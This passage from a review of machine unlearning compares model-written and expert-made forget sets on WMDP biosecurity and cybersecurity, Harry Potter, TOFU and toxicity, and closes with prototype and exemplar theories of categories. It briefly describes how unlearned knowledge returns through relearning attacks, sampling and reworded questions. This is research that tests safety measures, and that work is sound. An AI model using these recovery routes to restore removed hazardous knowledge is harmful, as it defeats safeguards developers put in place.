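In cybersecurity, the textbook set has a higher average utility than WMDP's own set, 17.3 against 15.0. That lead depends on one combination, rerouting on Mistral, in which the WMDP set cut the model's mathematics score from 50.2% to 3.7%. Without it, the WMDP set leads by 17.6 to 16.8. The cybersecurity test is also less able to distinguish good sets from bad ones, because the original models scored only 41.5% and 46.8%. Under RMU, both sets lowered Mistral's score to chance level, 24.4%. The keyword set,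 which had not changed Llama3's biology score, lowered its cybersecurity score to 23.0% and had the highest utility of any set for Llama3 under RMU.

"Expert-made" also means less in cybersecurity than in biology, since the WMDP cybersecurity set came from a keyword search of GitHub. Human collection evidently doesn't guarantee quality. Zhu and colleagues tested a second human-collected set, which another research group had scraped from write-ups of hacking competitions. Its average utility was only 4.3, and under RMU it cut Mistral's mathematics score to 4.5%.

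The textbook set did best on Harry Potter, where its reported utility was higher than that of excerpts from the novels in all six comparisons. With RMU on Llama3, the textbook set lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the novels from 75.6% to 26.2% and barely changed the mathematics score. The excerpts lowered accuracy only to 36.8% and cut the mathematics score from 75.3% to 20.6%. Two of the six comparisons need caution because the two sets have identical printed scores but different utilities.

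But no expert selected those excerpts to represent what a model knows about Harry Potter. The questions are about facts, which a textbook states outright but a novel often leaves readers to infer. So the result is good evidence that explanatory text can work better than the original text, but we can't infer much from it about whether a model can replace a biosecurity expert.

Zhu and colleagues also had Mistral and Llama3 write their own biology textbooks, and tested these with representation rerouting. Mistral's own text lowered its accuracy to 27.2%, slightly below the 28.0% it reached with the expert set, with little loss of general ability. Llama3's accuracy fell only to 53.1% with its own text, compared with 44.7% with Mistral's and 37.7% with GPT-4o-mini's, so the model that has to forget is not always the best writer of the forget set.

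### BiForget and a rerun that disagrees

Xu and colleagues nevertheless got much better results with BiForget, in which Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote its own forget set. With RMU, BiForget lowered biology accuracy from 71.1% to 26.5%, compared with 28.4% for the expert set, but both figures are so close to chance that the difference means little. The two sets differed more in their effect on general performance, with MMLU accuracy falling from 63.8% to 62.7% with BiForget and to 59.1% with the expert set. BiForget also used less than 40% as much text as the expert set.

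The advantage varies with the unlearning method. With ELM, BiForget again produced slightly more forgetting in biology (29.3% accuracy, against 32.2% for the expert set), but its MMLU score was also lower (57.3% against 61.6%). With OBLIVIATE, an earlier method that shares authors with BiForget, biology accuracy was 24.4% for BiForget and 32.1% for the expert set, and the MMLU scores were within a point of each other.

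In cybersecurity, the expert set lowered accuracy more than the BiForget set under all three methods. With RMU, accuracy fell to 26.3% using the expert set and 28.6% using the BiForget set. The gap was widest with ELM, at 27.1% for the expert set and 33.9% for BiForget. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the target model's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity, on which it scored 47.2% before unlearning, and say this made the forget set it generated less faithful.

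That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Leaving a fact out of the forget set does no harm if the model never learned it. The omission matters only if the model can use the fact but fails to write it down. Multiple-choice questions make this likely, because a model can pick out a correct answer that it would not produce unprompted. Xu and colleagues did not test this. Comparing models with stronger and weaker knowledge of cybersecurity would have made the explanation easier to judge.

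They also reran the other sets on Llama3. The table compares their RMU results with those Zhu and colleagues reported, again in percent.

| Forget set | Biology, first test | Biology, rerun | MMLU, first test | MMLU, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.0 | 71.1 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| Expert-made | 27.8 | 28.4 | 59.7 | 59.1 |
| Textbook | 49.2 | 33.0 | 59.7 | 45.0 |
| Filtered | 56.7 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 49.4 |
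| Keyword | 71.2 | 70.4 | 59.7 | 62.1 |

The biology results agree to within a point for every set except the textbook one, which brought accuracy to 49.2% in the first test and 33.0% in the rerun. MMLU also fell much further in the rerun, to 45.0%.

The MMLU figures from the first test contain a probable misprint. The four printed for Llama3 are nearly the same, and they match the 59.6% that Mistral scored before any unlearning. In the rows for Mistral, the keyword set appears to have raised MMLU from 59.6% to 62.8%, which would be odd for unlearning. The simplest explanation is that the two models' MMLU scores were swapped. The rerun supports this, since the filtered set scores 49.4% on Llama3, close to the 51.4% printed for Mistral and far from the 59.8% printed for Llama3. If so, the textbook set brought Llama3's MMLU score to 58.4%, and the 0.3% gain in general ability that Zhu and colleagues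 report becomes a loss of about 2.6%.

Even with the misprint corrected, the two tests' scores are still far apart, at 58.4% and 45.0%. Both groups used the same ranges of training settings, so the rerun may have used more aggressive settings within those ranges. Xu and colleagues also list one MMLU score for biology and cybersecurity together, whereas Zhu and colleagues tuned and tested each subject separately.

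The choice of settings matters because the utility formula can give a high score to an aggressive setting. The textbook set's utility on Llama3, calculated from biology, MMLU and GSM8K alone, is about 13 in the first test and about 19 in the rerun. The formula therefore ranks the model that lost 29% of its MMLU score higher, although a developer who wanted to sell access to a useful model would probably choose the other one.

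With ELM, the two groups even disagree about which set is better. Accuracy was 56.7% with the expert set and 45.0% with the textbook set in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but 32.2% and 60.2% in the rerun. A ten-point difference between sets on a single model and method therefore needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### Separating the data from the update

Xie and colleagues tested whether Llama3-8B-Instruct could unlearn a behaviour, toxic language, using data it had written itself. They compared this data with RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of prompts and responses, rather than with data made by experts.

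Their unlearning method trains a small add-on module to produce the unwanted text and then subtracts the module's weights from the model. It then adds a module trained on text to retain and subtracts a second forgetting module. To measure the result, they had the model continue each prompt 25 times. An automatic scorer called Perspective rated every continuation from 0 to 1, and they took the highest rating for each prompt and averaged these across prompts.

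On the harder prompts, the full method lowered this score from 0.731 to 0.305, while a single subtraction using the public responses lowered it only to 0.448. The full method also did less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, went from 7.21 to 7.55 with the full method and to 10.41 with the public data.

Those figures reflect two changes, since the full method uses different data and more steps. To isolate the effect of the data, Xie and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes or swaps one part of a method. They applied one subtraction to each dataset and adjusted its strength until the toxicity scores were similar.

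| Data for the single subtraction | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Public responses | 0.325 | 10.40 |
| Self-written, prompts from the same collection | 0.342 | 7.81 |
| Self-written, prompts from another collection | 0.338 | 9.62 |

Self-written data suppressed about as much toxicity with less damage. The remaining steps of the full method only modestly lowered toxicity (from 0.342 to 0.305) and perplexity (from 7.81 to 7.55), so most of the advantage in this task came from the data.

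The prompts also mattered. Perplexity rose by 2.4 instead of 0.6 when the same model responded to prompts from the other collection. The public data used as the baseline has almost the same perplexity in the main results and the ablation, but its toxicity score is 0.448 in one and 0.325 in the other. Self-written data does better than the public data whichever score is used.

Xie and colleagues suggest that self-written data works better because it resembles what the model learned in training. Another possibility is that the measure favours such data. They calculated perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which are human-written, like the public responses. Subtracting a module trained on human writing might make the model worse at predicting human writing in general, even if both datasets represented toxicity equally well.

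The same kind of ablation gives a different result when the model must forget how to recognise people's names but still recognise organisations, concepts, places and dates. Performance is measured by F1 score, which combines the share of correct names found with the share of the model's answers that are correct. With the score for people matched at about 0.25, the average for the other four categories was 0.280 with self-written data and 0.228 with public data. The full method raised that average to 0.493 and lowered the score for people to 0.143. On this task, the update procedure, including its training on examples to retain, accounts for most of the improvement.

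### Larger and newer models

All of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, released in 2024 or earlier. No published study appears to compare model-written and expert-made forget sets on a larger model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a new method with RMU for WMDP unlearning on Yi-34B-Chat, which has 34 billion weights, but it uses only the expert-made texts.

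The song and book experiments by Jha and colleagues, on six models with 7 to 32 billion weights, offer some evidence on whether results carry over between sizes, although no model wrote the forget sets. With one search method and one update method, the number of requested passages that the model could reproduce fell by 1.0% on Olmo-3-7B and by 43.1% on Olmo-3-32B, from the same family. Another update method worked well on the small models too, so size alone does not explain the difference. Still, a ranking of forget sets on an 8-billion-weight model may not hold for a frontier system.

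Better data can make forgetting more complete without making it more selective. Jha and colleagues also built forget sets from the exact passages in their test, which is as close to perfect data as a researcher can get. Averaged over the six models, these sets suppressed 99.4% of the requested passages, but also 86.3% of the passages from works that nobody had asked the models to forget.

The textbook results may understate what a model can now produce, because newer models have considerably more knowledge of biology than GPT-4o-mini. However, a current model might refuse to write the most relevant parts.

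### What a fall in accuracy shows

When WMDP accuracy falls to 25%, the model does no better than chance on those questions in multiple-choice form. It may still have the knowledge, and the forget set may have had the wrong boundary.

In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed how misleading such scores can be. They replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions, which an unlearned model should still answer, with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in WMDP's forget texts. The original model, Zephyr-7B, generally did slightly better with this change. After unlearning with RMU, the model's accuracy dropped by 28% across all subjects, to nearly the level of guessing.

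The unlearned model evidently reacted badly to the term itself. Many hazardous biology questions contain such terms, so a low WMDP score may partly measure a reaction to vocabulary. A model-written set could therefore lower the score by including the right terms, even if it contained few of the facts that make the subject dangerous.

Changing the form of a question can also bring answers back. Thaker and colleagues cite work on the Harry Potter model from 2023, which was trained to forget through sentence completion but still answered multiple-choice questions about the novels accurately. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that unlearned models do not forget when they generate text by random sampling, as chatbots usually do.

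A stricter test is to teach the model some of the forgotten facts again and see whether the others return. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) unlearned a set of facts from Llama-3.1-8B, retrained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the remaining 20%. It split the facts so that the two parts revealed as little as possible about each other. After unlearning with a variant of RMU, cybersecurity accuracy on the held-out part was 28.0%, and retraining raised it to 50.5%, which shows that some of the knowledge was still in the weights. Accuracy recovered less after other methods. With one of them, biology accuracy rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%. None of the comparisons between expert-made and model-written sets included this test, so two sets with equal scores may differ in how much knowledge they remove.

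Comparing forget sets on WMDP also favors the expert-made ones, because the same project wrote the questions and collected the expert texts, so both reflect the same view of what is hazardous. A model-written set that drew the boundary of biosecurity differently would score worse even if its boundary were equally reasonable. Thaker and colleagues similarly argue that when a benchmark supplies only a topic, its test questions end up defining what the model should forget. The WMDP paper warns that using its benchmark alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

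The scores are even less informative about what a forget set wrongly includes. One sample from the textbook biosecurity set describes the place of tea in Asian health customs. Training on it cannot help a model forget how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but WMDP cannot penalise its inclusion, and losing knowledge of these customs would barely change the score on a broad test such as MMLU.

A low score also doesn't confirm that a forget set covers its subject. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) compared the full WMDP forget sets with random subsets of them, using both RMU and NPO. The subsets lowered accuracy about as much as the full sets did and preserved general ability equally well. A set with only a fraction of the relevant texts can evidently earn about the same score as one with all of them. This doesn't mean that a set could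 omit a whole branch of biosecurity without consequence, because a random subset still draws on every part of the expert collection.

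## How much of the concept does the model leave out?

When researchers can count the facts a model knows about a person, the forget set the model writes from the person's name usually contains less than half of them. Giving the model an outline of the subject raises the share a great deal, but somebody has to supply the outline. The omissions matter less if training the model to forget some facts about a person also removes the rest, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether it does.

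### Counting what a model recalls

TOFU allows the clearest count because its invented authors appear only in the data used to fine-tune the model on them. Kim and colleagues took 20 of these authors and checked how many of their 400 question-answer pairs each procedure recovered. Before unlearning, the model (Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on TOFU) reproduced about 98% of the wording of the correct answers when given the original questions. So when a fact is missing from a forget set, the model could almost always have stated it if asked the original question.

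| Forget set | Items | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 392 | 0.177 | 0.094 |
| RWKU-style prompting | 4,000 | 0.158 | 0.258 |
| CONFS, initial claims only | 634 | 0.345 | 0.178 |
| CONFS with follow-up questions | 757 | 0.375 | 0.227 |
| CONFS with follow-ups and consistency check | 300 | 0.378 | 0.430 |
| TOFU's own pairs | 400 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

In free recall, a model lists question-answer pairs about the author. The bottom row compares TOFU's pairs with themselves and falls short of 1 because the judging is slightly noisy.

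Writing more text does not by itself improve coverage. RWKU-style prompting produced 200 items per author but recovered fewer than one fact in six. Its questions are about topics such as an author's writing style or the significance of setting in the novels, while many of TOFU's facts are details such as a parent's profession or the name of an award.

The follow-up questions in CONFS added only about 12 of the 400 facts. GPT-4o organises the model's claims, and replacing it with either of two much smaller open models left coverage at 0.374 or 0.350. Most of the loss therefore seems to happen when the model first lists what it associates with the name. It may list typical facts and skip unusual ones, though these counts do not test that.

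The matching is strict, so it understates coverage. For each original pair, a program retrieved the three most similar items about the same author, and GPT-4o judged whether any one of them expressed the same fact. A single item had to match both the attribute and its value and cover the whole original answer. CONFS often fails this test because it splits compound facts. For example, one TOFU answer gives an author's full name and says he was born in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CONFS produced one item linking him to Dhaka and another linking him to Bangladesh, and got no credit for either.

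Kim and colleagues inspected the misses and found that for more than half of them, the CONFS set contained at least one part of the answer. Counting half the misses as hits would raise coverage to about 69%, which is too high because a set can contain one part of an answer and miss the rest, and some of the parts have changed meaning. The Dhaka item, for example, is about the author's location rather than his birthplace.

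Checking only three candidates may also understate the coverage of larger sets, where near-duplicates can fill those three places and exclude a match. Measured coverage rose from 0.375 to 0.378 after the consistency check deleted more than half of the items. Deleting items cannot add facts, so differences this small are not meaningful.

The effects of unlearning also suggest that CONFS actually covers more than 38% of the facts. One method Kim and colleagues tried was gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. With TOFU's own pairs as the forget set, the average probability of the correct answers about the 20 authors fell to 0.448. With the CONFS set it fell to 0.521, while the average for the other authors stayed at 0.781. If 38% of the facts had fallen to 0.448 and the rest had stayed at 0.781, the average would be about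 0.66. The actual figure is much lower, so either CONFS covers more than the strict count indicates or the forgetting spread to facts outside the set.

MAGE, which follows a graph of associated entities, seems to leave different gaps. Li and colleagues compared it with DirectQA, in which the model writes and checks its own questions, on one TOFU author whose profile they divided into eight rows of attributes. They count six rows as covered by MAGE and three by DirectQA, although DirectQA gets one of its three wrong, giving the author's genre as Arabic culture and Middle Eastern landscapes instead of French literature. MAGE found the author's prize and several book titles but missed his gender and his parents' occupations. DirectQA found the occupations. One author is too few to rank the procedures, but it makes sense that a method built on named entities would miss facts that involve none.

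### Supplying an outline

Yamashita and colleagues measured coverage for real people. They counted only facts that the model could state correctly before unlearning, and checked how many appeared among the triplets it generated during unlearning. With open prompting, Mistral-7B produced 38.0% of these facts and Llama-3.1-8B produced 42.6%, even though each model wrote new triplets in every round.

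When the prompts also worked through the list of relation types, coverage rose to 88.0% for Mistral and 87.1% for Llama. The models already contained this knowledge, but the open prompts had not elicited it.

The improvement is real, but the test favours the version with the list. The relation types came from PARAREL, a hand-made collection of 38 relations with several phrasings of each, and Yamashita and colleagues also used PARAREL to select the facts in the test. The prompts therefore covered exactly the kinds of fact that counted. When the researchers ran the open version on Jesus Christ, the model listed miracles and teachings, which probably fall outside a general list of biographical relations. Such triplets would not raise the open version's score, and leaving them out would not lower the score of the version with the list. The 88% figure therefore describes only how well the model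 covered the kinds of fact on the list.

This limitation is minor for biographies, because one list of relations suits almost everyone and a privacy officer could extend it in an afternoon. Biosecurity has no comparable list. An outline of what makes biological knowledge dangerous would amount to a threat model, and model-written forget sets are meant to spare experts the work of writing one.

### Does forgetting reach the facts left out?

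Gaps in a forget set would matter less if forgetting spread from the facts in the set to other facts about the same subject. Kim and colleagues tested this in a controlled version of TOFU. For each of 20 target authors, they divided 15 question-answer pairs into three groups of five. They taught the model two of the groups and asked it to forget only one, to imitate an incomplete request. They kept the third group out of training for a separate test of requests that are too broad, which did more damage to retained knowledge. The model also learned all 20 pairs for each of the other 180 authors.

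The researchers then ran gradient ascent on the requested facts alone. The table gives the average probability the model assigned to the correct answers.

| Training steps | Requested facts | Omitted facts, same authors | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 12 | 0.921 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| 24 | 0.650 | 0.901 | 0.888 |
| 36 | 0.442 | 0.740 | 0.749 |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |

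The model partly forgot the omitted facts, but its recall fell about as much for authors whom nobody had asked it to forget. A developer who looked only at the target authors could easily mistake the fall from 0.996 to 0.624 for successful generalisation.

Kim and colleagues explain the result with gradients. The gradient of a set of facts is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, that gives how quickly the model's error on those facts would change if that weight changed. Gradient ascent moves the weights a small distance η along the gradient of the forget set, *g*<sub>F</sub>. For any other set of facts *D*, the resulting change in error is approximately

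$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F,\, g_D\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The inner product is large when both sets of facts depend on the same weights in the same way, and near zero when they depend on different weights.

To separate true generalisation from general damage, they subtract the effect on the retained facts:

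$$E_{\text{eg}} \approx \eta\,\big(\langle g_{\text{requested}},\, g_{\text{omitted}}\rangle - \langle g_{\text{requested}},\, g_{\text{retained}}\rangle\big)$$

A model with three weights might have a gradient of (4, 1, 0) for the requested facts, (0, 1, 4) for the omitted ones and (0, 1, 0) for the retained ones. The first gradient's inner product with itself is 17, so the model's error on the requested facts rises quickly. Its inner product with each of the other two is 1, so *E*<sub>eg</sub> is zero. The error on the omitted facts rises only through the middle weight, which all three sets share. In a real model, that shared part might be the general ability to answer questions in TOFU's style.

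In the experiment, the corresponding measure for the requested facts rose sharply while *E*<sub>eg</sub> stayed near zero. Repeating the analysis on the larger forget sets from free recall, RWKU-style prompting and CONFS gave the same result. This makes spreading a less likely explanation for the strong effect of the CONFS set, and undercounted coverage a more likely one.

The approximation describes one small step at a time and doesn't explain why two facts about one author share so little. Part of the reason may be how the model learned them. In TOFU, a model learns about each author from 20 short question-answer pairs, whereas it learns about a real celebrity from thousands of documents that mention many facts together. Facts learned from such documents could well be harder to separate.

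### Complete forgetting from an incomplete set

A result from Yamashita and colleagues seems to contradict this. Their open prompting covered only 38% of Mistral's knowledge of the targets, yet after unlearning the model failed every test question about them.

The stopping rule explains part of this, because training continued until the model had forgotten the omitted facts too. So it matters how much else the model had lost by then.

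The method trains on two kinds of text, sentences made from triplets and longer descriptions of the target. An ablation separated the two. The table gives Mistral's accuracy in percent. Every figure was 100 before unlearning, because the test included only questions the model had answered correctly.

| Text used for forgetting | Naming the target | Facts about the target | Naming other people | Facts about other people |
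|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplets only | 80.1 | 23.9 | 83.5 | 95.9 |
| Descriptions only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 33.1 |
| Both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 84.0 |
| Both, with the list of relations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.2 | 89.1 |

Training on the descriptions removes what the triplets miss, because each description mentions many attributes and training on all of its words suppresses nearly everything the model might write about the person. When Mistral was trained on the descriptions alone, it also lost two-thirds of the tested facts about other people. The researchers explain that removing individual attributes this way takes many updates. The triplets reduce that number by removing attributes directly. With both kinds of text, complete forgetting still meant that Mistral lost 16% of its facts about other people and Llama lost 30%. Llama also became unable to name other people from a description in about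 half of the cases where it had previously succeeded.

The triplets-only row is harder to reconcile with the TOFU experiment. Mistral failed 76% of the questions about the target's attributes while losing only 4% of its facts about others. If the triplets in that run covered about 38% of the facts, forgetting must have spread to many of the uncovered ones without much general damage. But Yamashita and colleagues give coverage only for runs that used both kinds of text. The triplets-only runs continued until the model could produce no more valid triplets, so they may have covered more. The targets were also real people, and the model wrote ten sentences for each triplet, which may help forgetting spread. Repeating the controlled split of requested and omitted facts on real people would resolve much of this uncertainty.

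Better coverage made forgetting more selective. With the list of relations, unlearning was still complete, but Llama kept 85.7% of its facts about other people instead of 70.3%. When the forget set names most of the facts, the less selective part of the training has less to remove. Li and colleagues found a related effect. When they let the forget set cover less of the model's own entity graph, forgetting became weaker, while nearby knowledge stayed fairly stable.

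"Complete" also has a narrow meaning here. The questions tested whether the model could fill in the person's name in a Wikipedia article and state attributes covered by PARAREL's 38 relations. A model could score zero on both and still describe a scandal that fits none of those relations.

### Knowledge a model holds but does not state

A direct question easily brings out the facts that CONFS missed in TOFU, but some knowledge may not come out even then. *Inside-Out* (2025) investigates whether models encode more facts in their weights than they express in their outputs, and defines this difference precisely. Given a question with several right and wrong candidate answers, an external function ranks the candidates using what the model expresses in its outputs, while an internal function ranks them using the model's internal states. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal function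 ranks the answers more accurately than any external one.

Across the three models tested, the internal method always measured more knowledge than the outputs showed, 40% more on average. With a gap of that size, a model whose outputs scored 50 would have an internal score of 70.

All the procedures for writing forget sets rely on text that a model produces, so they can miss hidden knowledge however many times the program repeats its prompts. The 40% figure does not directly measure missing coverage, though, because ranking supplied answers is easier than generating them. Hidden facts are also less of a threat while they stay hidden, and matter most when an attacker can fine-tune the model, since further training might make it output knowledge that it previously only encoded.

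### Facts recoverable from other facts

A model can also infer a fact that it can no longer reproduce directly. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley, who are siblings in the Harry Potter novels. A model may lose that fact but retain the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, which implies that they are siblings. A forget set that contains every statement of the sibling relation would still leave it recoverable.

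They tested this on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, which are considerably larger and newer than the models in the experiments above. They built a graph of relations between characters from the novels and kept the facts each model had learned. They then chose 100 facts for each model to forget, the ones supported by the most chains of other facts. This makes them unusually easy to reconstruct, so results on a random sample would probably be better.

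Their score measures how far unlearning weakens the chains. A chain's strength is the model's lowest confidence in any of its facts, because the inference needs all of them. If that lowest confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the chain scores 0.25. If the model gets any fact in the chain wrong, the chain scores 1. The table shows the results for gradient ascent on Gemma and the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

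| Facts in the forget set | Weakening of chains | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and a minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 |

Removing every supporting fact broke all the chains but ruined the model, whose score on a reasoning test fell from 0.814 to zero. The minimum cut is a compromise that removes only enough facts to break every chain the search found. Each fact has a weight that rises with the model's confidence in it, and the cut is the set with the lowest total weight. In the Weasley example, removing the fact that Arthur is Ginny's father would be enough, and the model could keep the fact that he is Ron's father.

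The score does not test whether the model makes the inference. The model may not use an intact chain, so the figures measure the opportunity for recovery rather than how often it happens.

Whether forgetting spreads beyond the forget set can depend on how the model is updated. Training all of Qwen's weights on the targets alone weakened the chains by 0.799, although the forget set contained none of the supporting facts. When Wang and colleagues instead trained a small add-on to Qwen, the scores for the targets alone ranged from 0.109 down to −0.643, depending on the unlearning method. A negative score means that the model became more confident of the supporting facts. Leaving those facts out of the forget set can therefore be nearly harmless when all the weights are trained but serious when only an add-on is trained.

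Unstated knowledge also affects the search for chains. When the search used only entities that Gemma mentioned in its answers, it found 828 valid chains, which covered 76 of the 100 targets. Wang and colleagues then added entities decoded from the model's intermediate layers with a technique called the Jacobian lens, which raised the count to 1,376 chains and 93 targets. Searching the graph built from the novels gave 2,794 chains and covered every target. For Qwen, the three counts were closer together, at 2,218, 2,618 and 3,197. Gemma's written answers left out many connections that its internal states contained, but adding the decoded entities still produced fewer chains than using the novels.

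If the aim is to forget Harry Potter altogether, Arthur's children belong in the forget set anyway, and better coverage would solve the problem. But sometimes the supporting facts lie outside the concept. A dangerous conclusion in biology may follow from several pieces of ordinary textbook knowledge, so a model could still infer it even if the forget set covered everything in its intended scope. The people making the request would then have to choose between accepting that risk and removing some of the textbook knowledge.

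### Why levelling diversity does not mean a complete set

BiForget has no list of known facts to check against, so it uses levelling diversity as the sign that a set is complete. One weakness of this measure is that it averages over a growing set. Xu and colleagues' own results give other reasons to doubt it.

In its mode for specific statements, BiForget has the target model rephrase each TOFU statement without adding facts. On the smallest TOFU split, this raised the diversity score by about 26%, from 0.435 to 0.547, even though the statements still covered the same facts. The score then levelled off, often within one round, because the rephrasings had become similar to one another.

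A high diversity score also doesn't reliably indicate a useful set. Among the five biology sets that Xu and colleagues compared, the expert-made one had the lowest diversity, 0.137, yet under RMU it produced far more forgetting than the filtered texts, which scored 0.337. The filtered texts can range from ecology to anatomy, so they can gain diversity from material unrelated to weapons. However, BiForget's own set had the highest diversity and also worked well.

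Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure depends on the prompts and on random sampling, and that it may cover a domain unevenly. To see how badly the stopping rule can fail, one could run an open-ended procedure on TOFU until its diversity levels off, then count how many of the 400 known facts it has found. Xu and colleagues used TOFU only for rephrasing, where the facts are given in advance.

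## What do prototype and exemplar theories say about where a category ends?

Psychologists have two main accounts of how people decide whether something belongs to a category. In prototype theory, people compare the new case with a prototype, a summary such as the average of the category's members. In exemplar theory, they compare it with exemplars, the individual members they remember. The two theories can predict different category boundaries from the same examples. Under either theory, though, a person has little reason to accept an unusual member that resembles none of the examples.

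Both theories departed from an older view in which a category has a definition, everything that meets it is a member, and all members belong equally.

### Family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, examined 20 items from each of six everyday categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They had 400 psychology students each list the attributes of six items, with a minute and a half per item. In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two, none did. On the older view, the items in each category should have shared several attributes that other things lack. Most of the attributes that did apply to every item could not define the category, because they also applied to things outside it. For example, "you eat it" is true of all fruit, but also of bread.

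Instead, the members had partly overlapping attributes, a pattern the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had called family resemblance. If four items have the attributes AB, BC, CD and DE, each shares an attribute with its neighbour, but the first and last share none.

Rosch and Mervis gave each item a score for how much it overlaps with the rest of its category:

$$R(i) = \sum_{a \,\in\, i} n_a$$

The sum runs over the attributes *a* of item *i*, and *n<sub>a</sub>* is the number of items in the category that have attribute *a*. Rosch and Mervis compared this score with typicality, which is how good an example of the category people judge an item to be. The rank correlations ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. They also ran experiments with invented categories of letter strings, where they could control the overlap. Strings that overlapped more with their own category were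 easier to learn and seemed more typical, so overlap probably helps cause typicality.

The weapon category covers a wide range of items. Gun, knife and sword were the most typical of the 20. Tear gas came eleventh and poison sixteenth, while words, foot and screwdriver took the last three places. The five most typical weapons had nine attributes in common, and the five least typical had none. Typicality is also a poor guide to danger, since fists ranked above both rockets and poison.

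When Rosch and Mervis described these results to people, most still felt sure that the members of a category had many attributes in common, even if they could not think of an attribute that had no counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people who hear a category's name think of its best examples, which do have a lot in common. Someone who defines "weapon" by thinking of guns and swords may therefore write a definition that leaves out poison, and feel confident that it is right.

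Less typical members also tend to belong to other categories, as a screwdriver is primarily a tool and only occasionally a weapon. When another 400 students wrote down three categories for each item, "weapon" tended to dominate the other categories listed more clearly for more typical weapons, with a correlation of 0.77.

These experiments measure differences within a category, not where it ends. Rosch and Mervis chose the 20 weapons in advance, so no one had to decide whether words count as weapons. They also presented family resemblance as a description of how categories are structured, without specifying the mental process people use to classify things.

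### Comparing a new case with remembered ones

Comparison with a prototype is the simplest process consistent with their results. A person forms an average of the members they have seen and accepts a new case if it is close enough to that average. In the usual version, each feature that matches the prototype adds a fixed amount of evidence, whatever the other features are.

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people instead compare a new case with stored examples and multiply the similarities of their features. If two things differ in colour and shape, their overall similarity is the colour similarity times the shape similarity, each a number from 0 to 1. One severe mismatch can therefore outweigh any number of matches. A shop mannequin resembles a human being in many ways, but nobody counts it as one because it is not alive.

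Medin and Schaffer tested this with cards that varied in colour, form, size and number of shapes. Each feature had two values, written here as 1 and 0. They assigned five cards to category A (1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111) and four to category B (1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000). The most common value of every feature in A is 1, so A's prototype is 1111. The card 1110 matches the prototype on three features and 1010 on only two, so prototype theory predicts that 1110 is easier to learn.

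Context theory predicts the reverse. The card 1010 is one feature away from two other A cards and from no B card, while 1110 is one feature away from one A card and two B cards. If every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, A's share of the total similarity is 0.85 for 1010 and 0.71 for 1110. The 32 volunteers averaged 3.3 errors on 1010 and 4.9 on 1110, as context theory predicted. Only 19 mastered the whole set within the 16 rounds allowed, but the other 13 also made more errors on 1110 than on 1010.

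In 1986, Robert Nosofsky published the generalized context model, which extends this idea from features with two values to measurable differences. With distances added up across features, the model is

$$d_{ij} = c\sum_k w_k\,|x_{ik}-x_{jk}| \qquad\qquad s_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}}$$

$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j\in A} s_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in A} s_{ij} + \sum_{j\in B} s_{ij}}$$

Here *x<sub>ik</sub>* is the value of the new case *i* on feature *k*, and *x<sub>jk</sub>* is the value of a remembered example *j* on the same feature. The weight *w<sub>k</sub>* is the person's attention to feature *k*, and the weights add up to 1. The sensitivity *c* sets how quickly similarity *s* falls as distance *d* grows. The probability of choosing category A is the new case's total similarity to the A examples, divided by its total similarity to all examples. The full model also allows other distance measures and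 a bias towards one answer.

*Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, a later paper on the model, points out that this version reproduces Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so adding distances amounts to multiplying similarities.

The same examples can give different boundaries, depending on the attention weights, which reflect how much each feature matters to the person. Suppose a new case matches the only A example in form but differs from it by one unit in colour, and matches the only B example in colour but differs from it by one unit in form. With a sensitivity of 4 and 90% of attention on form, the probability that the person classifies the case as A is 0.96. With 90% on colour instead, it is 0.04.

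### One unusual member

The two theories make different predictions in a small example with a single feature. Category A has members at 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line, and category B has members at 6, 7 and 8. Similarity is exp(−distance), and the new case is at 10.

The average of A is 4 and the average of B is 7, so the new case is 6 units from one and 3 from the other. Comparison with the averages gives

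$$P(A) = \frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-3}} \approx 0.05$$

Comparison with the exemplars gives

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{-9}+e^{-8}+e^{-7}+e^{0}}{(e^{-9}+e^{-8}+e^{-7}+e^{0})+(e^{-4}+e^{-3}+e^{-2})} \approx 0.83$$

Nearly all of A's total comes from the remembered member at 10, which matches the new case exactly. If that member was never listed, A's average moves to 2 and its total loses the large term. Both methods then give a probability of 0.007.

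The table adds a case at 5 and the region in which each method favours A.

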